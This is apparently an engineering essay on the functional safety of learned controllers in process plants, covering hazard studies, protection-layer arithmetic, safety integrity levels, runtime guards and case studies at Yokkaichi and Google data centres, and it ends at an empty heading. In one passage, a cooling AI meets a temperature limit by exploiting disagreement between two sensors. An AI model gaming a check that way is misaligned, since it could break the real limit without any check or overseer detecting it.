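River samples can reveal harm that a controller has been causing for weeks, but a pressure vessel can burst within minutes, so its protections have to be in place beforehand, and someone has to decide how much each one must reduce the risk. Chemical, oil and gas companies usually search for hazards, set a tolerable frequency for each possible accident, and add protections until the expected frequency falls below that figure. An AI system can enter this calculation as a cause of accidents or as a protection against them, and the calculation is most likely to go wrong when one system is both.

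### Finding the hazards

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which engineers and operators go through the plant's drawings one section at a time. They combine guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to describe ways the plant could depart from its design. For each departure, the team asks what could cause it, what harm it could do and which protections already exist.

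Suppose a learned controller sets how fast raw material flows into a reactor. The example and its figures are invented. As causes of "more pressure", the team might list a failed cooling pump, a blocked outlet and a controller that feeds the reactor too fast. In the worst case, the reactor bursts and kills someone. The existing protections are an alarm that prompts the operator to stop the feed, an automatic trip that closes the feed valve, and a relief valve that vents the reactor.

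The team could also say what would make a PID controller feed too fast, such as a pressure gauge that reads low. A learned controller might feed too fast even when every instrument is working. Adelard points out that many hazard analysis methods depend on knowing how each component responds to its inputs, which is typically not known for an AI component. The team can still assume that the controller might demand any feed rate at any moment, and ask whether the plant would survive. This shows the consequences but not how often to expect them.

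AI could also help with the study itself. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) suggests an assistant that retrieves earlier analyses and spots conflicting assumptions. It would be safer to use the assistant to check the study than to replace the meeting, because if the study misses a hazard, nobody will build a protection against it.

The next step is to set the tolerable frequency, which the company can reach by changing the design as well as by adding protections. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies that is better known as TR 5469, repeats an established order of priority: make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, then inform users. A feed pump too small to overfill the reactor would therefore be better than any alarm. In this example, the company can't use such a pump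 and will tolerate a burst no more than once in a million years.

### Counting independent layers

The team can now estimate how often the reactor will burst, using a method called layer of protection analysis:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × probability that each layer fails

The learned controller causes dangerous overpressure 0.1 times a year. The operator misses the alarm with probability 0.1, the relief valve fails with probability 0.01 and the automatic trip with probability 0.005. So

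0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0000005 a year

That is 5 in 10 million, half the tolerable frequency. A protection counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, can be tested, and is independent of the cause and of the other layers. Without that independence, multiplying the probabilities gives a figure that is too low.

Now suppose the same AI also drives the alarm display and decides which alarms the operator sees first. If it misjudges the reactor as healthy, it may feed too fast and also put the pressure alarm at the bottom of the list. The operator can't respond to an alarm that is out of sight. In the worst case this layer disappears:

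0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.000005 a year

The frequency has risen tenfold, to five times the tolerable figure, although every piece of equipment is still in place.

The effect is smaller if only some of the controller's errors hide the alarm. If half of them do, the operator misses 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 per cent of the dangerous events, and the frequency is 2.75 in a million. To stay within the target, the operator may miss no more than 20 per cent, so at most one in nine dangerous errors may hide the alarm. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a learned model meets this limit. An easier solution is a separate alarm, wired directly to its own pressure gauge.

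A shared input can do more damage than a shared display. If a soft sensor supplied the pressure reading to the controller, the alarm and the trip, one wrong estimate could defeat all three. Only the relief valve would remain, and the frequency would be 0.1 × 0.01, or once in a thousand years, which is 2,000 times the original frequency.

The first number in the calculation, 0.1 dangerous overpressures a year, deserves as much suspicion as the others. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the standard. The 0.1 is close to that limit. A learned controller has no long record to support such a figure, and if it caused an overpressure every year, the accident frequency would again rise tenfold. But engineers can count how often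 the protections have to act, and three dangerous overpressures in the first year would make 0.1 almost impossible to believe.

### Safety integrity levels

Designers use the same arithmetic to work out how reliable the trip has to be. Without the trip, the reactor would burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The target is once in a million years, so the trip may fail no more than once in 100 demands. Standards group such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by probability of failure on demand.

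| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The trip's probability of failure on demand is 0.005, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. If the AI display removes the operator's layer, the trip must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which is the edge of SIL 3. The company could therefore save money by not buying a separate alarm, but then have to buy a much better trip.

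These bands apply to safety functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. If a learned controller set off the trip every week, the trip would fall into this second category and the calculation above would no longer apply.

IEC 61508 is the standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and makers of safety equipment use it to develop their products. IEC 61511 adapts it for companies that design and run process plants. A SIL applies to the trip's sensor, logic and valve together. Suppose their failure probabilities are 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0025, which add up to the trip's 0.005. If a learned model with a failure probability of 0.05 replaced the logic, the total would be about 0.055 and the function would drop to SIL 1, even with a better valve.

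### Why learned models fit the standards badly

A SIL also requires more than a low probability of random failure, because equipment can fail in two ways. A valve that wears out fails at random, and engineers can estimate the probability from records of similar valves. A program with the wrong pressure limit has a systematic fault, which causes a failure every time the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults in software mainly by setting requirements for how it is developed. Developers write a specification, trace each requirement into the design, and review and test the result, using stricter methods at higher SILs.

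Engineers can't fully handle a learned model's failures as either systematic or random. Adelard regards them as systematic in principle, but finds it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can work out which inputs will cause them. However, many of the usual techniques for random failures require engineers to trace the effect of each component's failure through the system, which they can't do inside a complex model.

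High average accuracy can mislead here too, because risk reduction depends on how often the model fails in an emergency. If 20 of 10,000 test readings come from emergencies, a model that misses ten of those 20 and gets everything else right is 99.9 per cent accurate, but its probability of failure on demand is 0.5. ISO/IEC warn that training can give too much weight to common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

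To argue that a system is safe under British nuclear regulation, a developer normally has to provide evidence of excellent development and a thorough independent assessment. According to Adelard, both are difficult for AI. There is little settled good practice for developing AI, and following it would not remove faults as reliably as it does in ordinary software. Independent assessors can prove that the code running the model won't crash, but they often have to test the trained model as a black box.

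Engineers generally read the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as recommending against AI in safety systems, even for diagnostics. Some other safety standards forbid it. In Britain, AI is still not ruled out completely, because where no standard applies, a developer can argue from first principles that a system is safe. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. A learned model used to trip a reactor would meet both conditions.

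### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 tries to separate the uses of AI that existing methods can handle from those they can't. It first sorts the uses into usage levels by how closely the AI is connected to a safety function. The examples in the table apply these levels to the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Decides when to close the feed valve |
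| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | Checks the trip's pressure gauge for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can decide automatically | Helps write the trip's software |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't decide automatically | Helps write a diagnostic tool for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controls the feed and so changes how often the trip must act |
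| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Forecasts energy bills on an isolated computer |

The other scale concerns the technology. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. Class III covers AI for which developers can't identify such methods. A formula with three coefficients fitted to data might be in class I, because an engineer can inspect the coefficients and compare them with known physics. A deep neural network is more likely to be in class II or III, even if the ordinary software library it runs on is in class I.

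The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adopts the text of TR 5469 unchanged, combines the two scales. Existing methods suffice for class I, and for any class at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements suited to the use. For class III at those levels, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published TR 5469. They also limit levels A1 to C to models that stop learning before deployment.

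The reactor's learned controller is not part of any safety function, but it is at level C. If it is a class III neural network, TR 5469 therefore offers no adequate method for assuring it. The trip alone is not enough, because a bad controller makes the trip act more often. The alarm display is arguably a more serious problem. Once the calculation relies on the operator's response, the display is part of a safety function and belongs at level A, whatever the supplier calls it.

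TR 5469 only provides information. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. Developers are to use Part 1 together with existing safety standards, according to its entry at the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. The latest step recorded for Part 3 in ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, is a vote on the committee draft that closed on 11 April 2026. National bodies comment at this stage, so the text could still change.

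IEC is also revising IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Part 2 of the new edition reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to its entry. A draft scope published by BSI covers class I software, and class II software if the developer also meets the requirements of TS 22440. This would give some learned models a recognised route into safety functions for the first time. Until TS 22440 is final, developers of class II software can't know exactly what they will have to meet.

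### Three ways to justify using AI

The classes describe the technology, but a plant owner still has to argue that a particular use is acceptable. Adelard identifies three claims that can support this argument: the AI's failures are harmless, something else prevents the hazard, or the AI reduces risks larger than the one it leaves behind. Under British practice, the remaining risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the owner must reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

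To claim that failure is harmless, the owner has to show that the plant can tolerate everything the AI might output. A mechanical stop on the feed valve could help, because no software error can open the valve past it. But the owner has to check combinations as well as single values. A high feed rate may be safe in a cool reactor, and a high temperature may be safe with a slow feed, but the two together may cause a runaway reaction.

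Adelard adds that being harmless is not enough to justify using AI, since a random number generator behind the same valve stop would be just as harmless. The owner also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

The layer calculation is an example of the second claim, that something else prevents the hazard. It allows the controller to fail once in ten years because the operator, the trip and the relief valve can deal with the failure. This claim is usually the strongest for a controller with dangerous outputs, because most of the evidence concerns ordinary equipment. It also requires that equipment to be independent.

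The third claim requires comparing two risks, and the owner may not be able to measure either very well. The claim is weak if the only gain is cheaper production, since ALARP concerns risk and the people near the reactor don't benefit from the company's energy savings. It is more persuasive if the AI prevents accidents that nothing else would.

An owner can make all three claims about one plant. For the reactor, the owner might argue that a slightly impure batch harms nobody, that the trip and relief valve deal with overpressure, and that an AI leak detector prevents more fires than it causes accidents.

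### Should AI be part of a safety function?

The case against using AI for overpressure protection is strong because, as in the heated tank, a gauge measures the danger directly and a fixed limit is enough to decide when to act. A learned model would add new ways to fail without detecting anything the gauge can't. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to become part of a safety function only in rare cases. Even then, they would add steps that existing safety standards don't cover, such as analysing the risks the AI introduces and monitoring its input data for changes.

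Other dangers are harder to measure. A conventional gas detector responds only to gas that reaches it, so it may miss a leak if the wind blows the gas away. A learned model connected to a camera might detect the gas cloud, or a worker who has walked into a dangerous area. For ISO/IEC, the potential for new methods of risk reduction is the reason to consider AI for safety functions at all. A 2025 mailing list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, raises the possibility of one day having to defend a decision not to use AI that would have prevented an accident.

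In these cases, the alternative to the AI may be no detection at all. A model that misses three leaks in ten would be far too unreliable for a reactor trip, but here it would still catch seven in ten of the leaks that existing detectors miss.

False alarms can cancel the benefit, though. Suppose leaks that conventional detectors miss cause a serious fire once in 10,000 years, and the camera would prevent 70 per cent of these fires, or 7 per 100,000 years. If the camera also shuts the plant down needlessly five times a year, and each restart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident, it adds 5 accidents per 100,000 years. The plant is then only slightly safer, and with more than seven false shutdowns a year it would be more dangerous than without the camera. The company could instead connect the camera to an alarm and have an operator check the picture before shutting anything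 down.

A sensible compromise is to let AI add protection but not remove any. The camera may raise an alarm or close the feed valve, but it cannot block the conventional trip, and the plant has to meet its tolerable frequency without counting the camera. TR 5469 allows for this at level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The arrangement suits a reactor better than a sewage works, where an unnecessary shutdown could itself cause the harm.

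After a few good years, it will be harder to leave the camera out of the calculation, because the owner may want to count it and test the relief valve less often. The mailing list post mentions a view that protections weaker than SIL 1, which reduce risk less than tenfold, should not face very strict rules. Its author would still want to know how the developers managed their requirements and versions, and to see solid proof that the concept works. This seems right, because even a fivefold reduction in risk matters if the company then removes another protection that provided the same reduction.

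Combining AI models reduces risk less if they tend to fail in the same conditions. If two leak detectors each miss 10 per cent of leaks and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if the second detector also misses half of the leaks that the first one misses, perhaps because both work poorly in fog, together they miss 5 per cent. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe ways to make shared failures less likely, including separate teams, different training data and different kinds of sensor. For leaks in fog, a second camera-based model from another company may help less than a microphone that picks up the hiss of escaping gas. Before the owner could claim a SIL for the pair, someone would have to measure how often both miss the same leak, which takes far more tests than measuring either one alone.

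## Fixed limits and fallbacks around a learned controller

Automatic trips and relief valves can fail each time a bad command from a learned controller forces them to act, so engineers place a runtime guard between the controller and the equipment. The guard checks commands while the plant runs and blocks or corrects unsafe ones. The simplest guard is a fixed limit on how far a valve can open, and more elaborate guards recalculate the limit from the state of the plant.

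We can compare fixed limits and fallbacks using a hypothetical storage tank that has a floor area of 2 m² and overflows at 4 m. Liquid leaves at 0.5 m³ a minute, and a learned controller sets the inflow, up to 0.8 m³ a minute. The level is now 3.8 m.

### Clamps

A clamp replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe one that Google used on the fans and water valves of a server floor. Their controller learned by trying random settings on live equipment, so they limited both the settings and the size of each change:

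u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with −Δ ≤ v ≤ Δ

Here u is the setting, v is the random change, and Δ is the largest change allowed in one 30-second step. If a fan is limited to 90 per cent of full speed and is now at 88, a change of +4 raises it only to 90. Lazic and colleagues based the permitted ranges on past operation, and they limited the size of each change because large jumps can wear out the hardware.

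A model trained on three hours of random trials ran the cooling at about 7 per cent lower cost than one trained on a week of ordinary records, when both held temperature and pressure near their targets. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the ordinary records contained little information about the effects of other settings.

Engineers can verify a clamp without knowing anything about the model behind it. But a clamp does not change with the state of the plant. An inflow of 0.8 m³ a minute raises the tank level by 0.15 m a minute, which is harmless when the tank is half full but makes it overflow in 80 seconds if the level is already 3.8 m. To be safe at every level, the cap would have to be 0.5 m³ a minute, the same as the outflow, and then the tank could never refill. Even that cap would not prevent an overflow if the outlet pump stopped.

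### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex design lets the learned controller run the plant without restriction until the plant gets close to an unsafe state. A monitor then switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. They also have to verify the monitor, but not the learned model.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to switch. Suppose the tank's simple controller just closes the inlet valve, which takes a minute. If liquid enters at the full rate for that minute, the level rises by 0.15 m, so the monitor must switch at 3.85 m or lower. If it reads the gauge every ten seconds, the level can rise another 2.5 cm between readings, so the threshold drops to about 3.82 m. A monitor that waited until 3.95 m could let the tank overflow even if the simple controller worked perfectly.

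Designers also need a rule for switching back to the learned controller. If it regained control as soon as the level fell below 3.82 m, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. Requiring the level to fall to 3.5 m first would prevent this.

Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, because conventional software often can't do the AI's job. This seems right for tasks like recognising objects in a camera image, but too pessimistic where the AI only makes a process cheaper to run. In those cases the fallback can be less efficient than the AI, as long as it keeps the plant safe. Closing a valve is enough for the tank, but at a sewage works that can't stop, the fallback has to keep treating the water.

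### Filters that make the smallest change

A safety filter corrects individual commands and leaves the learned controller in charge. Write h for the distance to the limit, which for the tank is 4 m minus the level, or 0.2 m. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast the distance is changing, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α at 0.1 per minute, the remaining distance may shrink at a rate of no more than 10 per cent a minute. The level may therefore rise by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 m a minute. Over a floor of 2 m², that is 0.04 m³ a minute more than the outflow:

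inflow ≤ 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.54 m³/min

If the controller outputs 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.54, the closest value that satisfies the condition. An output of 0.52 passes unchanged. At a level of 2 m, the limit would be 0.9, so the filter would change neither value.

The condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If the controller's command stays at 0.8, the gap shrinks from 20 cm to about 7 cm after ten minutes and 1 cm after thirty, but the tank does not overflow. Control engineers call h a control barrier function.

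A larger α lets the controller use more of the tank but leaves less time to react. With α at 1 per minute, the filter would permit the full 0.8 until the level reached 3.85 m and would then have to close the valve quickly, so the level could overshoot if the valve were slow.

The filter also needs an accurate value for the outflow. If the outlet partly blocks and the outflow drops to 0.3 m³ a minute while the filter still uses 0.5, the tank overflows in under two minutes. A clamp needs much less information about the plant, which is a good reason to keep one behind the filter.

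### When the gauge is wrong

Now suppose the outflow is correct but the level gauge reads 0.3 m low, showing 3.5 m when the true level is 3.8 m. The filter calculates a distance of 0.5 m and permits an inflow of 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6 m³ a minute.

If the controller keeps commanding 0.8, the liquid reaches the rim in about five minutes. The gauge then shows 3.7 m, so the filter still permits 0.56 m³ a minute, and 60 litres a minute spill over the side. The level in a full tank can't rise, so the reading stays at 3.7 m and the spill can continue indefinitely. The filter's calculations are all correct. The Simplex monitor would not help either if it used the same gauge, because 3.7 m is below its threshold.

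If engineers know that the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, they can set the filter's limit at 3.7 m and give up 0.6 m³ of storage. This doesn't work for a gauge that sticks, because its error keeps growing as the tank fills.

A stuck gauge contributed to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which involved no AI. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. On the evening of 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms all depended on its reading, so none sounded. The control room staff were used to relying on alarms, so nothing prompted them to act.

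The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after testing. The contractor's staff did not fit the padlock, apparently because they thought it was only meant to prevent tampering. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warns that a switch of this type can appear to work when tested and still be inoperative in normal use.

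Petrol was overflowing by 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday. HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* reports that it affected 600 businesses and more than 2,000 homes.

A learned controller with a perfect safety filter would have failed in the same way if it had relied on that gauge. The switch was the right kind of protection because it measured the level separately, but nobody had made sure it was left working after each test. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor dealt with the problem effectively.

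Comparing flows with levels can reveal a stuck gauge. If 0.6 m³ a minute enters the example tank and 0.5 m³ leaves, the level should rise by half a metre in ten minutes, so a reading that hasn't moved must be wrong. This was harder at Buncefield, where the staff had little control over the flow from two of the three pipelines and did not have ready information about incoming fuel. The comparison can't detect a gauge that always reads 0.3 m low, because its reading still changes at the right rate.

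Extra gauges can catch a constant error. Lazic and colleagues used the median of each local group of sensors so that one failed sensor would have little effect. If three gauges on the tank read 3.8, 3.8 and 3.5 m, the median is 3.8 and the filter sets the correct limit. But if all three calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and someone fills it with a liquid 8 per cent lighter than usual, they will all read about 3.5 m at the same level. A float switch near the rim would still work because it doesn't depend on the pressure.

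### Three things a monitor can watch

Adelard groups automatic monitors by what they check. An environment monitor checks whether the AI is still operating in the conditions it was designed for, a health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the model, and a behaviour monitor checks the model's outputs. Clamps and safety filters are behaviour monitors.

An environment monitor is simple when it checks a single temperature, but much harder with dozens of readings, because each can be normal while the combination is new. Developers can train a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but the detector learns what is familiar from the same data as the controller, so gaps in the data affect both. Adelard adds that all such methods assume the training data match what the system will meet in service, and that some make the model's predictions less accurate. It advises against relying heavily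 on these detectors. Developers should make the model itself more robust, and the hazard analysis should examine what happens when the detector misses an unfamiliar input.

A stricter option is to run the AI only on inputs that engineers have already tested. Adelard considers this safe but self-defeating in many cases, since handling new inputs is one of the main reasons to use AI. For a controller with only a few inputs, such as the tank's, the loss might be small.

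Health monitors usually depend on a confidence score. A developer can train the model to produce one, or derive it from the strength of the output signal or from how stable the output is when the input changes slightly. Adelard regards all such scores as approximations at best and rejects treating them as probabilities. A reported confidence of 99 per cent therefore doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a hundred, and an engineer can't use 0.01 in a layer of protection calculation on that basis.

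Behaviour monitors avoid some of these problems because they can use ordinary engineering knowledge, such as the height of the tank. But they reduce performance. Tight limits are easier to check but may rule out the unusual settings that made the AI worth installing.

The gauge's low reading could pass all three checks. A reading of 3.5 m is within the normal range, the model's training data probably includes many like it and its confidence may be very high, and the filter accepts an inflow of 0.6 m³ a minute. Only another measurement would show that something was wrong.

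### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials uses AI to run a column at Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature, and the job had not been successfully automated with conventional controllers.

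The automation company Yokogawa sells a reinforcement-learning controller that is now in use at a customer's plant. All the performance figures come from Yokogawa or the customer. Yokogawa (2022), which announced the first trial, says the company built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. Engineers then checked the controller against past operating data, including how it behaved when problems had occurred. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.

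The controller first ran the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days (840 hours), there was no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Fixed rules limited the controller's commands. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could also switch the controller off.

An off switch is a weak safeguard if operators feel they need permission to use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that during a trial of an AI controller, operators phoned several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI turned out to be working well.

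The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, with a matching cut in carbon dioxide. The comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, not the plant's total steam use.

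Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the controller changed. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. If there was a new version, the records of the trial and of the following year cover two different models.

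The latest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored. In it, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura describes more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. This is good evidence that a learned controller can handle daily operation, but, like the heated tank's first year, it is weak evidence about rare failures. A count of how often the limits and interlocks were triggered would be more informative, but none of these accounts includes one.

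Sakura also stresses that the AI was never the only safety barrier. This matters at Yokkaichi because the fallback for these two valves is largely a person, which is the fallback Adelard expects. Stopping the AI returns the column to its ordinary control system, which had never managed the valves without an operator's help. After four years, some operators may have had little practice managing them.

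### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Google's cooling software at first only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that these recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent at one live data centre. It also reports a 15 per cent cut in overhead, the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers need. At a site that used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, this would save 1.8 units, or about 1.6 per cent of the site's total energy use.

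Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let the software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The software discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to conventional rules, and operators can also switch to those rules at any time.

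Google also accepted smaller savings at first to keep the AI within a narrower operating range. The reported saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured the saving against the data centres' past performance, so other improvements made during the same period could account for part of it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with a better comparison. It tested a similar controller at two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI alternated daily with the conventional controller supplied by Trane, a building management company. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each change of controller. The AI used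 about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as often.

These are company figures too, since the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane. Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand, so the saving at an average site could be larger. But the AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, and the tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the saving over a full year might be smaller.

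Researchers disagree about whether Google's data centres count as a success for reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane experiments but leaves out the data centres, because it finds no public primary source showing that Google used reinforcement learning there rather than another form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, call their own algorithm similar to the one used in the data centres. For someone choosing a cooling system, the quality of the comparison behind a savings figure matters more than whether the system used reinforcement learning. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 40 per cent figure from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that such figures may be of little use in predicting what another operator would save.

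In the Trane experiments, the software generated up to 100,000 possible commands at each step, all of which satisfied 59 limits on the commands themselves. It then filtered out those likely to break any of 24 limits on later sensor readings, such as water temperature. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the AI kept to the limits on commands, but could only predict whether it would keep to the limits on readings.

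Ten neural networks made the predictions, and the software added a margin based on how much they disagreed. With a limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C), an average prediction of 44.5 °F and a standard deviation of 0.8 °F, the total would be 45.3 °F, so the software would reject the command.

Ten models with the same fault might agree closely and all be wrong, which supports Adelard's caution about confidence scores. For example, early models, trained on records from the conventional controller, often made predictions that did not depend on the proposed command. That controller had rarely varied its settings, so a model could predict its records well without learning what the settings did.

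Sometimes the limits contradicted each other, so no command could satisfy them all. The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. When no command was left, the software returned control to Trane's conventional controller. It did the same if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, and a person then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. Waiting for a breach is acceptable when the result is slightly warm water, but in a chemical reactor the handover would have to come before the limit is reached, as it does at 3.82 m in the tank.

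The AI also learned to work around sensors that disagreed. At one point, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading on the main pipe to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was at 47 °F, and the AI was breaking the limit without any check detecting it.

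## What testing can show before deployment

Tests reveal only the problems that arise under the test conditions. For example, a cooling controller that exploits disagreement between two sensors will pass every test in which the sensors agree. Developers therefore usually test a learned controller in several stages, each closer to the real plant. The early stages can include thousands of emergencies but are only partly realistic, while the later ones are realistic but may include no emergencies.

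### Six stages of testing

Suppose a learned controller moves the heated tank's set point between 75 and 85 °C. Developers first test its model on held-out data, which are plant records they did not use for training. This shows how well the model predicts the temperature on unfamiliar days. Readings taken a minute apart are almost identical, so a model trained on the readings from 10:00 and 10:02 can estimate the 10:01 reading from those two alone. Developers should therefore hold back whole months rather than random minutes.

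Held-out data from a tank that always ran at 80 °C can't show what would happen at 84 °C, and the steady records from Google's cooling system have the same limitation. Before the next stage, developers should report errors during start-ups, faults and high temperatures separately from the average. They should also check the final version on records they never used to choose between versions. A team that compares 50 versions on the same records and keeps the best will overestimate that version's accuracy, for the same reason that Upadhye's model overestimated the strength of the concrete it picked.

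A simulator responds to the controller's actions, so engineers can jam a valve or make a thermometer stick at one reading thousands of times without risk. But the controller may end up suiting the simulator better than the plant. Suppose the liquid warms by 3 °C a minute with the steam on, and the steam valve starts to close at 88 °C. If the simulated valve stops the steam after 10 seconds, the temperature peaks at 88.5 °C. If the real valve is stiff and takes a minute, the temperature reaches 91 °C and sets off the 90 °C alarm. Engineers should compare the simulator with records of past upsets, then repeat the tests with slower valves, noisier thermometers and other plausible errors. A controller that passes only with the simulator's best-fitting settings isn't ready for the next stage.

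Next, engineers install the controller on the computers that will run it in the plant and connect them to the simulated tank. This hardware-in-the-loop testing mostly reveals faults in timing and connections. A simulator may pause while the model computes, but a real tank keeps warming. A temperature may arrive in Fahrenheit, or a computer may send a zero when it restarts. Engineers should unplug the network cable and cut the power, checking each time that the conventional controller takes over and the 105 °C trip still works. These tests will not detect errors in the simulated tank itself.

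In silent running, the controller receives readings from the live plant instead of a simulated tank, but its commands go only to a log. Engineers can now see how it responds to drifting thermometers, missing data and unfamiliar raw materials, but not how its commands would affect the plant. If the controller keeps choosing 84 °C while the plant stays at 80 °C, the log doesn't show whether 84 °C would have been safe. The silent run should last long enough to include start-ups, cleaning and different seasons. Before it ends, engineers should be able to explain every large disagreement with the existing controller and every command that the runtime guard would have blocked.

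When the controller starts advising operators, some of its choices begin to affect the plant, but the results also depend on the operators' judgement. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, five of them dangerous, and the operators reject all five, so the plant's record shows no incidents. If the same controller acted alone every five minutes, it would issue a dangerous command about every 17 hours. Engineers should therefore examine rejected advice as if operators had followed it.

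Testers should score a model's advice separately from its diagnosis. A model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend an unsafe action, as Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADMITBench*, a framework for testing industrial language models. Their framework rules out any recommendation that fails one of five basic checks, however good the rest of it is. Advice to wait, verify a reading or call someone with more authority can be the right answer. They add that no score amounts to permission to deploy.

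The last stage is limited live control, perhaps between 79 and 81 °C on shifts with extra staff. Engineers can now see for the first time how the controller and the plant affect each other over days, for example whether a small oscillation grows. Success at 81 °C is only weak evidence that the controller will work at 85 °C, so engineers should widen the range in steps. Before the trial, they should decide what would end it, such as one unexplained trip. During it, they should count every trip and blocked command.

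### How many clean trials are enough

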